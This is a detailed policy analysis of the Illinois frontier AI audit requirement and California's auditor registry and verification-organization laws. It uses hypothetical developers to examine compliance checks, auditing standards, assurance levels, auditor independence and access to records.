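An auditor can reach different conclusions about a developer's compliance and its controls. For example, a developer might test all five of its new models on time only because one engineer remembered each deadline, with no checklist and nobody else who would have noticed a missed test. The developer complied fully that year, but its controls are poor, and it may well miss a test after the engineer leaves. The assessment of controls may therefore be more useful than the assessment of compliance for predicting next year's conduct.

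Auditors usually check whether a control would work if people followed it, and then whether people did follow it. The word "empowerment" suggests that the Illinois auditor should check both. For example, an auditor who reviewed only a safety officer's written authority to delay a release would miss meeting minutes showing that the head of product twice went ahead despite the officer's objections.

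### What a compliance audit leaves out

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations". That sounds more like a model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Audits and evaluations are easy to confuse because a framework is largely about evaluations, and the auditor has to check whether the developer carried them out.

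Suppose a framework promises that only ten named employees can open the files containing a model's weights. Four kinds of specialist could examine that promise or the risk behind it:

- A compliance auditor compares the access logs with the list of names.
- A security assessor tries to reach the files by some other route, such as a stolen password.
- A model evaluator tests what a thief could do with the model.
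- A reviewer of the framework asks whether a limit of ten people is enough protection against a foreign intelligence service.

Section 10(d) clearly requires only the compliance auditor's work. The logs could match the list even if the files were easy to steal, the model were dangerous and the limit were a poor safeguard.

Cooley writes that AI audits require companies to substantiate their judgments about model safety and show that their protections work. The Act's text doesn't generally require this, but a compliance auditor will sometimes have to look at a model's abilities, partly because the Act bans false statements. If a developer announces that its model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent, an auditor can't judge whether that is false without evidence about the model. The developer's own test results should usually be enough, because the Act exempts statements that were reasonable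 and made in good faith. The auditor can ask what evidence the company had when it made the announcement.

The framework can also require measurements. A developer might promise that its filters will stop at least 99 percent of dangerous requests in a standard test. To confirm that, an auditor has to examine the test results or have someone repeat the test, because meeting minutes and signatures aren't enough.

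In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring or analyzing a model or an organization. They want auditors to do both, and to compare companies with industry best practices as well as their own policies. They also want audits to cover risks such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. The Illinois audit is mostly verification, with some evaluation of the company's internal controls. Its framework requirements concern only catastrophic risk.

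Illinois also gives the auditor no standard for judging whether a framework is good enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit "relatively modest" because it checks compliance without judging whether the safeguards are adequate, and Akerman describes the law as "narrow in scope". Under a federal blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the federal government would set minimum standards for frameworks, which Illinois has not done, and independent assessors would verify that developers meet them (ARI 2026).

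### A weak framework and a strict one

The consequences are easiest to see with two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch.

Alder's framework is four pages long and mentions all ten topics. Its only commitment on testing is that Alder will assess each model "using methods it considers appropriate". Before each release, a manager spends an afternoon asking the model about pathogens, writes half a page of notes and approves the model. The auditor finds the notes and approvals. Alder has therefore substantially complied with its framework, and the auditor has no material deviations to report.

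Birch promises much more. Its framework requires six named tests before each release, a review by outside biologists, and delivery of all results to a safety board at least 14 days ahead. For one release, the board receives the results of one test only nine days ahead, finds nothing alarming in them and approves the model.

Birch has broken its framework. One auditor could reasonably treat the delay as immaterial because the board still had time to read the results. Another might regard the 14 days as an essential safeguard against rushed decisions and report a material deviation, along with Birch's explanation. Anyone who compared that report with Alder's would probably think Alder was the safer company, although Birch almost certainly knows far more about what its models can do.

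The auditor has few ways to correct this impression. A recommendation under the second item must concern the developer's processes for ensuring compliance, so it isn't an obvious place to tell Alder to run better tests. The auditor has more room in the methodology section, and could write there that Alder's framework contains 30 commitments, of which only four were specific enough to check. Nothing in the Act forbids this, and a careful reader would learn a lot from it.

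An auditor can object if Alder leaves out one of the ten topics, but a very thin answer is probably acceptable. For example, Alder could arguably cover the use of third parties to assess risk by writing "we do not currently use them."

When Birch learns that the test will be late, it could also change the 14 days to seven and then release the model. The Act gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, and doesn't expressly require publication before the change takes effect. As written, it could allow Birch to comply by publishing the new rule four weeks after the release. The auditor would need to establish when someone with authority adopted the change and whether the published justification was true. Backdating the change would be far more serious than a late test result.

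California has not settled how much detail a framework must contain either. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, lists this among the design choices the state faces as it implements SB 53. If California officials press developers for detailed frameworks, Illinois auditors will probably have more to check, since a company has little reason to write a separate, vaguer framework for Illinois.

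### Which auditing standards apply

The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The May 11 version mentioned only best practices. The Act doesn't explain "generally accepted auditing standards", a term with an established meaning in accounting that doesn't fit this kind of audit very well.

American accountants normally use it for the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) on auditing financial statements. Illinois has used similar language in other laws and usually explained it:

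- For audits of local governments, the Illinois General Assembly defined the phrase as auditing standards generally accepted in the United States, and required a licensed certified public accountant or the equivalent.
- For compliance audits of state agencies, the Illinois General Assembly named the AICPA's attestation standards and the federal government's auditing standards.

Illinois's auditing law, in the *2023 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2023), also lists compliance audits separately from financial audits. These laws apply to public bodies, not AI companies. But they suggest that if the Illinois auditor borrows from accounting, the attestation standards are a better model than the rules for financial statements.

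In an **attestation engagement**, an accountant examines something other than financial accounts, such as a company's compliance with a contract, and reports whether it meets stated criteria. Here, the criteria would be section 10 and the developer's framework. The accountant identifies each requirement, decides what evidence would show that the company met it, and collects that evidence, often from a sample.

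The attestation standards also require suitable criteria, which means that different accountants applying the criteria to the same facts should reach similar answers. Birch's 14-day rule would easily qualify, but Alder's promise to use methods it considers appropriate probably would not. A strict accountant might refuse to give an opinion on Alder's promise, which would at least warn readers that it was empty.

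Accountants also distinguish between two levels of assurance:

- With **reasonable assurance**, they gather enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as "the company complied in all material respects".
- With **limited assurance**, they do less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest that the company failed to comply.

Illinois doesn't specify a level of assurance. The report's required contents point toward reasonable assurance, because an auditor can hardly describe whether a developer substantially complied, and assess its controls in detail, by reporting only that it found no problems. The AICPA's standards generally don't allow accountants to give limited assurance on compliance with a law, so an accountant who followed them would have another reason to provide reasonable assurance.

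It's not clear that every auditor must follow those standards. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, who expected both "small boutique firms" and large international accounting firms to perform the audits. A small AI safety firm without certified accountants could not normally issue an AICPA attestation report. If the phrase meant only the AICPA's standards, it would exclude many of the firms Didech had in mind. It could plausibly be read more loosely, to mean that the auditor uses accountants' methods for evidence, sampling and documentation and adds the best practices of AI safety specialists.

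AI safety has few settled practices to add to the accounting standards. Those standards cover how to collect evidence and word a conclusion, but not how to test whether a model can help with weapons, how many tests are enough, or how similar the tested model must be to the released one. Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as "nascent".

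The NYU center suggests that the Agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Guidance on sample sizes and the expected level of assurance would help a good deal, even without agreement on how to measure AI safety. Otherwise, each developer and its auditor will settle these points in a private contract, and two reports with the same wording could reflect very different amounts of work.

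### How deep the audit goes

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but check more for themselves at the higher ones and eventually look for deliberate deception.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
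|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system and some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to systems, decision records and staff | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
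| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, processes and relevant staff | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Hardware checks and logs confirm compliance, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

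Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are loose. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

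The Illinois Act doesn't mention these levels, and the audit it requires doesn't match any of them exactly. On the company side, AAL-2 is the closest match. The auditor must find out whether the developer followed its framework. An AAL-1 audit can't detect gaps between documents and practice, but an AAL-2 audit can, at least in the areas the auditor samples. Its methods include reading release checklists and decision records and interviewing staff about how they make decisions. The example conclusion for AAL-2, that a company followed its release procedure, could appear almost unchanged in an Illinois report.

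The technical requirements of the Illinois audit may fall below AAL-1. Even at that level, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities and try to get around the system's safeguards. An Illinois auditor can often produce all seven items without doing either, unless the framework contains promises that only a test can verify.

An Illinois audit could be more thorough than this if the developer and auditor agreed. It would have trouble reaching AAL-3, however, because auditors at that level cannot take payment from the company they examine, and in Illinois the developer normally pays.

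A developer could also try to buy a much more limited audit, such as a three-week review of its policies and a signed statement from management. That would be hard to reconcile with the duties to assess internal controls in detail and to follow auditing standards. But the Act sets no minimum number of hours, interviews or tests, so the report's description of its methodology may be the only public indication of how much work the auditor did.

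### Checking a promise about biological weapons

To illustrate what an AAL-2 style compliance audit would involve, suppose Birch's framework also makes the following promise. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, Birch will test whether the model gives someone with basic training in biology meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Birch will test the version it plans to release, and the safety board will receive the results at least 14 days before the release and approve the release in writing. If the score exceeds a set threshold, Birch will switch on special filters before the release.

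The auditor starts with a list of releases because a list of tests would omit any that were never run. Birch's staff name three models released during the year. The auditor checks this list against Birch's transparency reports, product announcements and deployment logs, and finds a fourth release, an update in August.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the danger that auditors will examine a company's best-known system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. Birch's product team says the August update was too minor to need a test. Under the framework, a modification is substantial if it adds more than 5 percent to the computing power used in training. The training log shows that the update added 8 percent, so Birch should have tested it.

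The auditor then breaks the promise into parts and checks each part for the other three models.

| What Birch promised | Records the auditor uses | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Test each model | Test plans, the models' answers and the scores | Complete records for all three |
| Test the version that it plans to release | Identifying codes in the test and deployment logs | Two match; Birch trained the third model for six more days after its test |
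| Deliver results 14 days before release | Date of delivery and date of release | 21, 16 and 15 days |
| Get written approval from the safety board | Signed minutes | The board approved all three before release |
| Use filters if a model exceeds the threshold | Scores and records of the filter settings | One model exceeded it, and its filters were on from the first day |

The filter settings should be checked again later in the year because an engineer could loosen them after the release. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of change "configuration drift", and it can make an earlier finding out of date even when the model stays the same. Birch's change log shows no such change.

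On a strict reading, the third model's six extra days of training are a deviation, because Birch didn't test the version it released. Birch's engineers say the extra training only improved the layout of the model's answers. The auditor checks the training data, finds that it supports their account, and decides that the deviation isn't material. If the extra data had included biology papers, the auditor would have had good reason to decide that the deviation was material.

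The records could also be wrong, so the auditor has an independent biologist rescore 50 of the 400 answers from one test. The biologist's scores are close to Birch's, which makes it more likely that the test took place as described, but doesn't show that the questions were hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability. If they were too easy, Birch would still have kept its promise, unless the framework set a standard for the questions.

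Next, the auditor compares the results with Birch's public statements. Birch announced in December that every model it released that year had gone through biological-weapons testing. The August update made this false. Whether the statement broke the law depends on whether the mistake was material and whether the good-faith exemption applies. The auditor records that the product team estimated the computing power by hand and that nobody checked the figure before the announcement.

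The auditor might then conclude that Birch substantially complied with section 10, with one material deviation, the missing August test. A stricter auditor could decide that missing one test out of four rules out substantial compliance, and the Act wouldn't settle the disagreement. Either auditor would include Birch's explanation in the report and could recommend that its release software block any model without a test record. In the assessment of internal controls, the auditor would identify the underlying weakness, which is that the safety board does its job well but reviews only the models that the product team chooses to send it.

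## Who may be an auditor

Birch's auditor had to read training logs, judge the quality of a biology test and write a conclusion that officials could rely on. Few firms can do all three. Under the Illinois Act, a developer may hire any firm that meets short tests of competence and independence, without state approval.

### Competence in Illinois

Section 10(d) of the Illinois legislation requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

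The experience requirement applies to the firm rather than to each person it sends. An accounting firm that hired two AI safety researchers as contractors in 2026 would have the experience the Act mentions, even if it sent six accountants and no researchers to a developer in 2028. It may still lack competence, because experience is only one part of that requirement and six accountants might not notice that a biology test was too easy. The staff list in the report would at least let an attentive reader see that the researchers were missing.

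A start-up founded in late 2027 by five respected safety researchers, by contrast, would have plenty of expertise but would barely have employed anyone. The Act sets no minimum period of employment, so a few months may be enough. The founders would also have to show that they can audit, which means sampling records, documenting evidence and resisting pressure from a client's lawyers. The next-door neighbor whom Senator Curran worried about would now fail without AI safety expertise.

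The Act doesn't make clear to whom the auditor must demonstrate its competence. In practice the developer first decides whether the auditor is competent, and the attorney general could object later by suing the developer for failing to have the required audit. The auditor faces no penalty under the Act, and Illinois doesn't license or register AI auditors. Developers therefore have a reason to pick a well-known firm, but a developer could still learn only after the audit that its auditor wasn't competent enough.

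### Independence in Illinois

Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment contingent on the audit's results or base its amount on them. Other conflicts among the people involved only have to be disclosed in the report.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest". In the AICPA's ethics code for accountants, the term essentially means ownership of a company's shares or debt, or a right to acquire them. A court could read the Act's term more broadly, to include other ways one company profits from another's success. The narrow reading is probably better, because legislators used the broader phrase "conflicts of interest" in the same subsection when they wanted disclosure rather than a ban.

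The ban also seems to apply only to the audit firm, not to its staff. If the lead auditor owns $2 million of the developer's shares, the report must list that conflict, but the ban may not cover it. The attorney general could still argue that such an audit doesn't meet the Act's requirement to be "independent", so a sensible firm would keep that person off the team.

### California's registry

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The laws set requirements for auditors, and no developer has to hire one, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls the laws "new audit requirements".

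From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps). According to the final text on CalMatters, an applicant must supply its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services, and the California laws under which it conducts audits. It must also file a standard operating procedure that identifies the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its methods' accuracy, though it may redact trade secrets.

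GovOps must post a prominent statement that registration isn't an endorsement. The law requires no exam or minimum experience, and it states no ground for refusing a weak applicant who files the right documents. A developer's claim that its auditor is "state-registered" is therefore very weak evidence of the auditor's quality.

The rules on conduct are stricter, and in several places they cover what Illinois leaves to disclosure.

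| | Illinois Act | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | The firm needs demonstrated competence, including experience with frontier safety experts | The assigned team must collectively have the skills for the audit |
| Ties to the developer | No financial interest in either direction | No financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Pay | May not depend on the results | Reasonable pay is allowed; pay tied to the results would probably fail the general rule on ties |
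| Auditor's own work | No specific rule | The auditor may not review it |
| Moving from developer to auditor | The report lists any conflict | A 12-month wait for people who had a material role in the subject of the audit |
| Moving from auditor to developer | The report lists any conflict | No job talks during the audit, but no wait afterwards |
| Sanctions on the auditor | None in the Act | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

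A weakness of the final law is that an auditor can sign a favorable report and apply for a job with the developer days later. An earlier draft, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in July 2025, barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit.

AB 1405 also bars auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report violations of its rules. The Illinois Act's whistleblower section restricts only developers, so a junior auditor in Illinois whose boss told her to soften a finding would need to rely on other laws for protection.

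Licensed accountants must register too, but the law treats them as meeting the independence and report requirements if they follow California's accountancy law and the AICPA's code and attestation standards. This avoids making accountants follow two overlapping sets of rules, although the AICPA's rules don't match AB 1405's exactly. If GovOps finds that an accountant has broken the rules, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

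Fees could deter auditors more than the paperwork would. Before the final amendments, GovOps estimated that the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might decide not to register. The legislature could prevent this by paying part of the cost from general funds.

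### Independent verification organizations

SB 813 creates a more selective status, the **independent verification organization** (IVO), for AI auditors that GovOps has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the measurements and methods for doing so. Under the text on GovBuddy, GovOps must publish the application requirements and criteria by January 1, 2028. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge market rates, but its pay must not depend on the result.

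GovOps must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. To help with the standards, it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology unusually well, but some of their employers will later hire the IVOs whose entry criteria the engineers helped write.

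Designation is closer to state approval than registration is, because GovOps must judge the organization's expertise. But designation is not an endorsement of any AI model the organization assesses.

The Illinois Act gives an IVO no special standing, but a California designation would be good evidence of competence in Illinois. The Illinois audit duty also begins on January 1, 2028, and SB 813 sets no date for the first designation, so developers may have to hire the first Illinois auditors before any IVO exists.

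Developers have a modest legal reason to hire an auditor voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The 2025 version of the bill would have given developers much stronger protection by creating a presumption that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care.

Other states have done less. Virginia's HB 797 only ordered a study, so it sets no rules on who may be an auditor. TechNet, in a letter quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813, pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and warned that states could adopt conflicting standards.

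### Does an Illinois audit require California registration?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so most Illinois audits may involve a California company. The ban on unregistered auditors starts in 2029, so it can't affect an audit finished in 2028. Whether it applies to Illinois audits from 2029 on depends on two provisions of AB 1405 that don't fit together well.

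A covered AI audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". The simplest reading is that "state law" means California law, and the requirement that registrants list California laws supports this. On that reading, the definition would not cover an Illinois auditor's check of compliance with an Illinois statute.

But on the plain wording, the stronger argument is that the definition depends on which controls the auditor assesses, not on which state ordered the audit. Suppose a San Francisco developer has one framework for both states and one release checklist to ensure staff follow it. The developer needs the checklist to comply with SB 53, so an auditor who tests it for the Illinois report is assessing a control that California law requires.

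A separate clause in AB 1405 might still allow an unregistered auditor to do the Illinois audit. Under that clause, AB 1405 doesn't affect an audit required by another statute that "becomes operative prior to the effective dates of this chapter". The Illinois duty starts a year before January 1, 2029, when the ban begins, so the clause protects it if that is the effective date. The clause doesn't protect it if the effective date is January 1, 2027, when California laws passed in 2026 normally take effect.

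The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization explained the clause in July 2025 as a way to avoid disrupting audits required before the registry opened. That version would have expired when the registry opened. The final version doesn't expire, so it could exempt Illinois audits permanently, which probably no one intended. A court might instead decide that "any other statute" means only California statutes.

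Where an auditor works may also affect whether California's rules apply to it. An auditor who reads documents in the developer's San Francisco office is clearly conducting an audit in California. A Chicago firm that works entirely remotely has a better argument that the rules don't apply, although it is still selling to a California customer.

GovOps could settle much of this through its power to adopt regulations. Until it does, an auditor with a California client would be wise to register. The law sets no specific penalty for never registering, but an opponent could call the audit unlawful, and few developers would want that.

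### Four hard cases

**Free access and computing credits.** A developer might give a nonprofit evaluator with a $10 million annual budget free use of its models and $1 million in computing credits for general research, then hire the evaluator as its Illinois auditor. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations but has received free model access and credits.

The Act guarantees the auditor the access it needs for the audit, so that access is not a problem. The research credits are harder to classify. They give the nonprofit no ownership, so on the narrow reading they aren't a financial interest. The Act expressly permits payment for the audit, but the credits aren't payment for it. Under AB 1405, GovOps would have to ask whether the credits would reasonably be expected to impair the evaluator's independence. The risk of losing a tenth of its resources probably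 would, but the risk of losing $20,000 of credits probably wouldn't.

The nonprofit could reduce the problem by getting a fixed supply of credits in writing before the audit starts. If the developer can cancel the credits whenever it likes, it can punish a bad report without changing the fee. If it promised more credits for a clean report, it would arguably break the ban on payment that depends on the results.

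Some accounting firms that might audit AI developers also buy or resell the developers' products. In 2024 PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and in 2025 Deloitte and Anthropic announced a plan to give Claude to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff. Buying a product is fairly harmless to an auditor's independence, since a firm can be a demanding customer. Reselling is worse, because a report that frightened customers would reduce the auditor's own sales.

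Illinois's ban clearly covers a reseller that owns the developer's shares, but it is doubtful whether it covers one that only earns sales commissions. California's general rule covers business relationships, but a licensed accountant can rely on the AICPA's code instead. That code treats marketing a client's products as a threat to independence if the arrangement is material to either side. A $20 million resale business might be immaterial to a firm with $50 billion in revenue but matter a great deal to the partner who runs it. The safest course is for a firm not to audit a developer whose products it sells.

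People who know how a frontier laboratory tests its models have usually worked at one. Barring all former employees from auditing would leave auditors who are independent but easy to mislead. Illinois sets no waiting period for former employees and relies on the list of conflicts of interest in the audit report.

California's 12-month rule would stop an engineer who ran a developer's biology tests until last month from auditing those tests now. It would not stop an engineer who left 14 months ago, even one who wrote the testing procedure that the developer still uses. The ban on reviewing one's own work may not apply either, because it covers work that "the auditor" did for the company, and the auditor is arguably the engineer's new firm, which had nothing to do with the procedure. The general duty of objectivity should still keep the engineer away from that part of the audit. Former employees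 may also hold shares in their old company for years, so an audit firm should ask about shares as well as when they left.

Every auditor that wants to be hired again has a conflict of interest, because a harsh report could lose it the client. Suppose the fee is $2 million a year and the firm hopes for four more years of work, worth $8 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, its expected cost to the firm is $3.2 million, more than the fee for the current audit.

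Illinois forbids developers to tie an auditor's payment to the results, but a developer that dislikes the results can still pay the auditor in full and hire a different one the next year. The law doesn't require a minimum contract length, regular rotation or an explanation for the change. A developer can also interview several firms, ask how each would interpret "material deviation", and choose the most lenient. AB 1405 doesn't clearly prevent these practices either, because it allows reasonable pay for an audit and has no rule on reappointment.

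An American public company that changes its financial auditor must disclose the change and any recent disagreements with the old auditor. A similar rule in Illinois would cost little and make dismissing a strict auditor more embarrassing.

### Who could do the work?

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects, as Bos does, that the profession doesn't exist. That is fair if the profession means people with a common qualification, shared methods and someone to discipline them. But Illinois doesn't need a whole profession by 2028. It would need only 120 people even if all twelve companies on METR's list were covered and each audit took ten. Three kinds of organization could supply them.

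Accounting firms know how to gather evidence, document it and defend a conclusion, and their members hold licenses that can be revoked. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work much like accounting firms. But most accounting firms lack deep knowledge of frontier models, and their growing business with AI developers will, or should, disqualify some of them from auditing particular clients.

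Safety evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know how to look for dangerous abilities and can tell when a test is weak. However, they tend to be small, and most of their experience is in studying models rather than checking a company's records. They are also used to working on developers' terms. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Such approval would be a serious flaw in a compliance audit, even if it may be tolerable in voluntary research.

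If a developer's framework promises that an outsider will test a model before release, an evaluator that runs the test and later becomes the auditor has to check whether its own test fulfilled that promise. AB 1405 forbids auditors to evaluate assessments that they materially designed or carried out for the company. The organizations that know a developer's models best may therefore be ineligible to audit that developer, at least for the parts of the framework that cover their own tests.

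Security and certification firms fall between the two. They regularly check access controls, change logs and incident procedures, which make up a good part of a framework. One such firm, A-LIGN, supported AB 1405. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that another, Schellman, had certified its AI management system under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. This is a useful precedent because Schellman examined how the company manages AI rather than what a model can do. But the standard isn't specifically about catastrophic risk, and a specialist in access controls may lack expertise in pathogens.

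California legislators have sometimes overstated the supply of suitable auditors. In 2025 an Assembly committee answered doubts about AB 1405 by naming three existing AI audit firms, Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL. It listed all three because of New York City's law on hiring tools. Measuring whether a hiring tool favors men is quite different from deciding whether an AI developer kept its promises about biological weapons.

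The most likely solution is for a team to do the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia where no single organization has all the expertise, and the Illinois Act lets auditors contract with experts. An accounting or certification firm could lead the audit and sign the report, while safety evaluators judge the technical evidence. The lead auditor would have to understand the evaluators' work well enough to take responsibility for it, and the conflict-of-interest checks would have to cover every member of the team.

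Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* raises a longer-term worry that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is more of a problem for an auditor judging whether a test could reveal a new ability than for one checking signatures and dates. A firm that is competent in 2028 may not be in 2030 if it doesn't keep hiring.

### Is registration premature?

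Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of a July 2025 hearing, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce's witness, Laura Bennett, called AB 1405, the bill to register these auditors, "premature". Bennett said that there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, and that a registry without them would produce inconsistent audits and "breed distrust".

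The sponsor replied that the bill didn't require anyone to undergo an audit and only made auditors accountable. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive compared registered AI auditors to financial auditors, without whom investors would have little reason to trust a company's accounts.

The Chamber's coalition objected to AB 1405 partly by describing it as a mandatory auditing regime, which it wasn't. In a joint letter, the Chamber and three technology associations also said auditors should be independent, follow clear standards, and face consequences for misconduct. The Assembly privacy committee reasonably took this as an argument for rules on who may audit. The final version of the bill has rules on independence and lets GovOps investigate and remove auditors. Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2029.

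The Chamber still opposed AB 1405 in August 2026, and it has a good point about standards. The bill requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few exist for frontier safety. Developers can use a registry to see who is offering audits, and GovOps can use it to see whom to investigate, but a registry can't ensure that two auditors reach the same conclusion. SB 813's working groups might eventually help make audits more consistent.

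The Business Software Alliance made a different argument, that a general framework for auditors would commit California to audits before lawmakers had decided which problems needed them. This fear is realistic. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also describes a growing number of policymakers, companies and advocates calling for independent assessments. But if lawmakers are going to require audits anyway, it is better to set basic rules for auditors first, unlike Illinois, which started with the audit requirement.

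### Taking the choice away from the developer

Under all the rules so far, the developer still picks and pays its auditor, which creates a basic conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. It would be modeled on the body that inspects the auditors of American public companies.

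In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed exploring licenses for evaluators and using government money or pooled funds so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer. A draft federal bill from the same month would have a federal center license and discipline independent verification organizations (IVOs), but large developers would still hire their own IVOs twice a year. Licensing protects against incompetent auditors much better than it protects against auditors who favor the developers that hire them.

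Illinois could strengthen its audit requirement by borrowing from the Gujarat experiment. Each large developer would pay into a fund, and the Agency would choose an auditor at random from an approved list, excluding firms with conflicts of interest. A second firm would repeat part of the work. The Agency already collects a share of its administrative costs from each large developer, so it will have a way to bill them. Legislators would have to amend the Act, though, because it now requires developers to retain the auditor themselves.

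Assigning auditors at random would be harder with AI laboratories than with factories. If only four firms were competent and two had conflicts of interest with a given developer, only two would be left to draw from. The developer would also have to open its most sensitive records to a firm that it didn't choose and might not trust to keep them safe. The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and rechecked all at once, so its main result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

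As a compromise, the developer could choose an auditor from an approved list but commit to it for three years at a fixed fee, and could end the contract early only with the Agency's consent. The auditor would still want to be rehired in the fourth year, but it could write harsh reports in the first two years without risking the following year's income.

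## What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer withholds important records. Section 10(d)(1) of the Illinois Act therefore gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security protocols on the auditor to protect its trade secrets, confidential business information or cybersecurity, or to protect national security or public safety. Examples in the Act include limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials, a requirement to read materials on the developer's premises, and confidentiality terms.

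### Handling and withholding

These examples all control how the auditor handles a document, but none stops the auditor from reading it. A developer that treats its biology test questions as a trade secret can require the auditor to read them in a locked office, but the clause doesn't expressly allow the developer to withhold them.

A developer would have a weak argument that withholding a document is a very strict security protocol, even though the list of examples isn't exhaustive. Courts usually interpret a general term in light of the examples that accompany it, and in all of these examples, the auditor sees the material. Legislators also gave developers an express power to redact, but only for documents they publish. Letting developers redact the auditor's copy as well would make little sense, because the auditor is entitled to the unredacted text.

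The developer has a better argument for withholding a document if the auditor doesn't need it. Access depends on what the auditor must put in its report. To check Birch's promise to deliver test results 14 days before a release, the auditor needs the results and the two dates, but not Birch's training methods or customer contracts. The auditor needs somewhat more because it must also assess internal controls in detail. For example, emails in which a product manager pressed the safety officer to hurry could matter even if Birch met every deadline.

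The Act expressly gives the auditor unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, so the developer can't claim that a redacted paragraph of its framework is irrelevant.

It is less clear whether the auditor is allowed to see incident reports. Developers send them to the state instead of publishing them, and the audit probably doesn't cover the duty to report. But an auditor can hardly check whether staff followed the framework's incident procedures without seeing what happened in a real incident.

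### When a protocol becomes a refusal

A sensible test is whether the auditor can obey the protocol and still do the work its report requires. The Act doesn't state this test, but it follows because the Act ties access to the auditor's obligations.

Suppose Birch has 3,000 pages of relevant test records and lets the auditor read them on site for one day, without taking notes. At two minutes a page, one person could read 240 pages in eight hours, or 8 percent of the records. Ten people could read most of them, but without notes they would struggle to compare a date in a log one person had read with a date in meeting minutes another had read. Birch would technically have shown the auditor everything, but in substance it would have refused access.

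Changing the terms changes the answer:

- Birch allows six weeks on site and lets the auditor take notes, but the notes stay in a locked cabinet in Birch's office. This is slow and annoying, but the auditor can check its draft against the notes before signing.
- Birch bans notes for a single page that lists the pathogens in its test. The auditor can read the page, confirm that the test covered the list, and record that it did so.
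- Birch's lawyers read the auditor's notes and delete whatever they consider sensitive. This is dangerous, because the developer could remove evidence of its own violations. It might be tolerable if Birch logged each deletion and the auditor could challenge it.
- Birch forbids the auditor to mention that it asked for a record and didn't get it. This protects no secret in the record itself, and it could make the report misleading.

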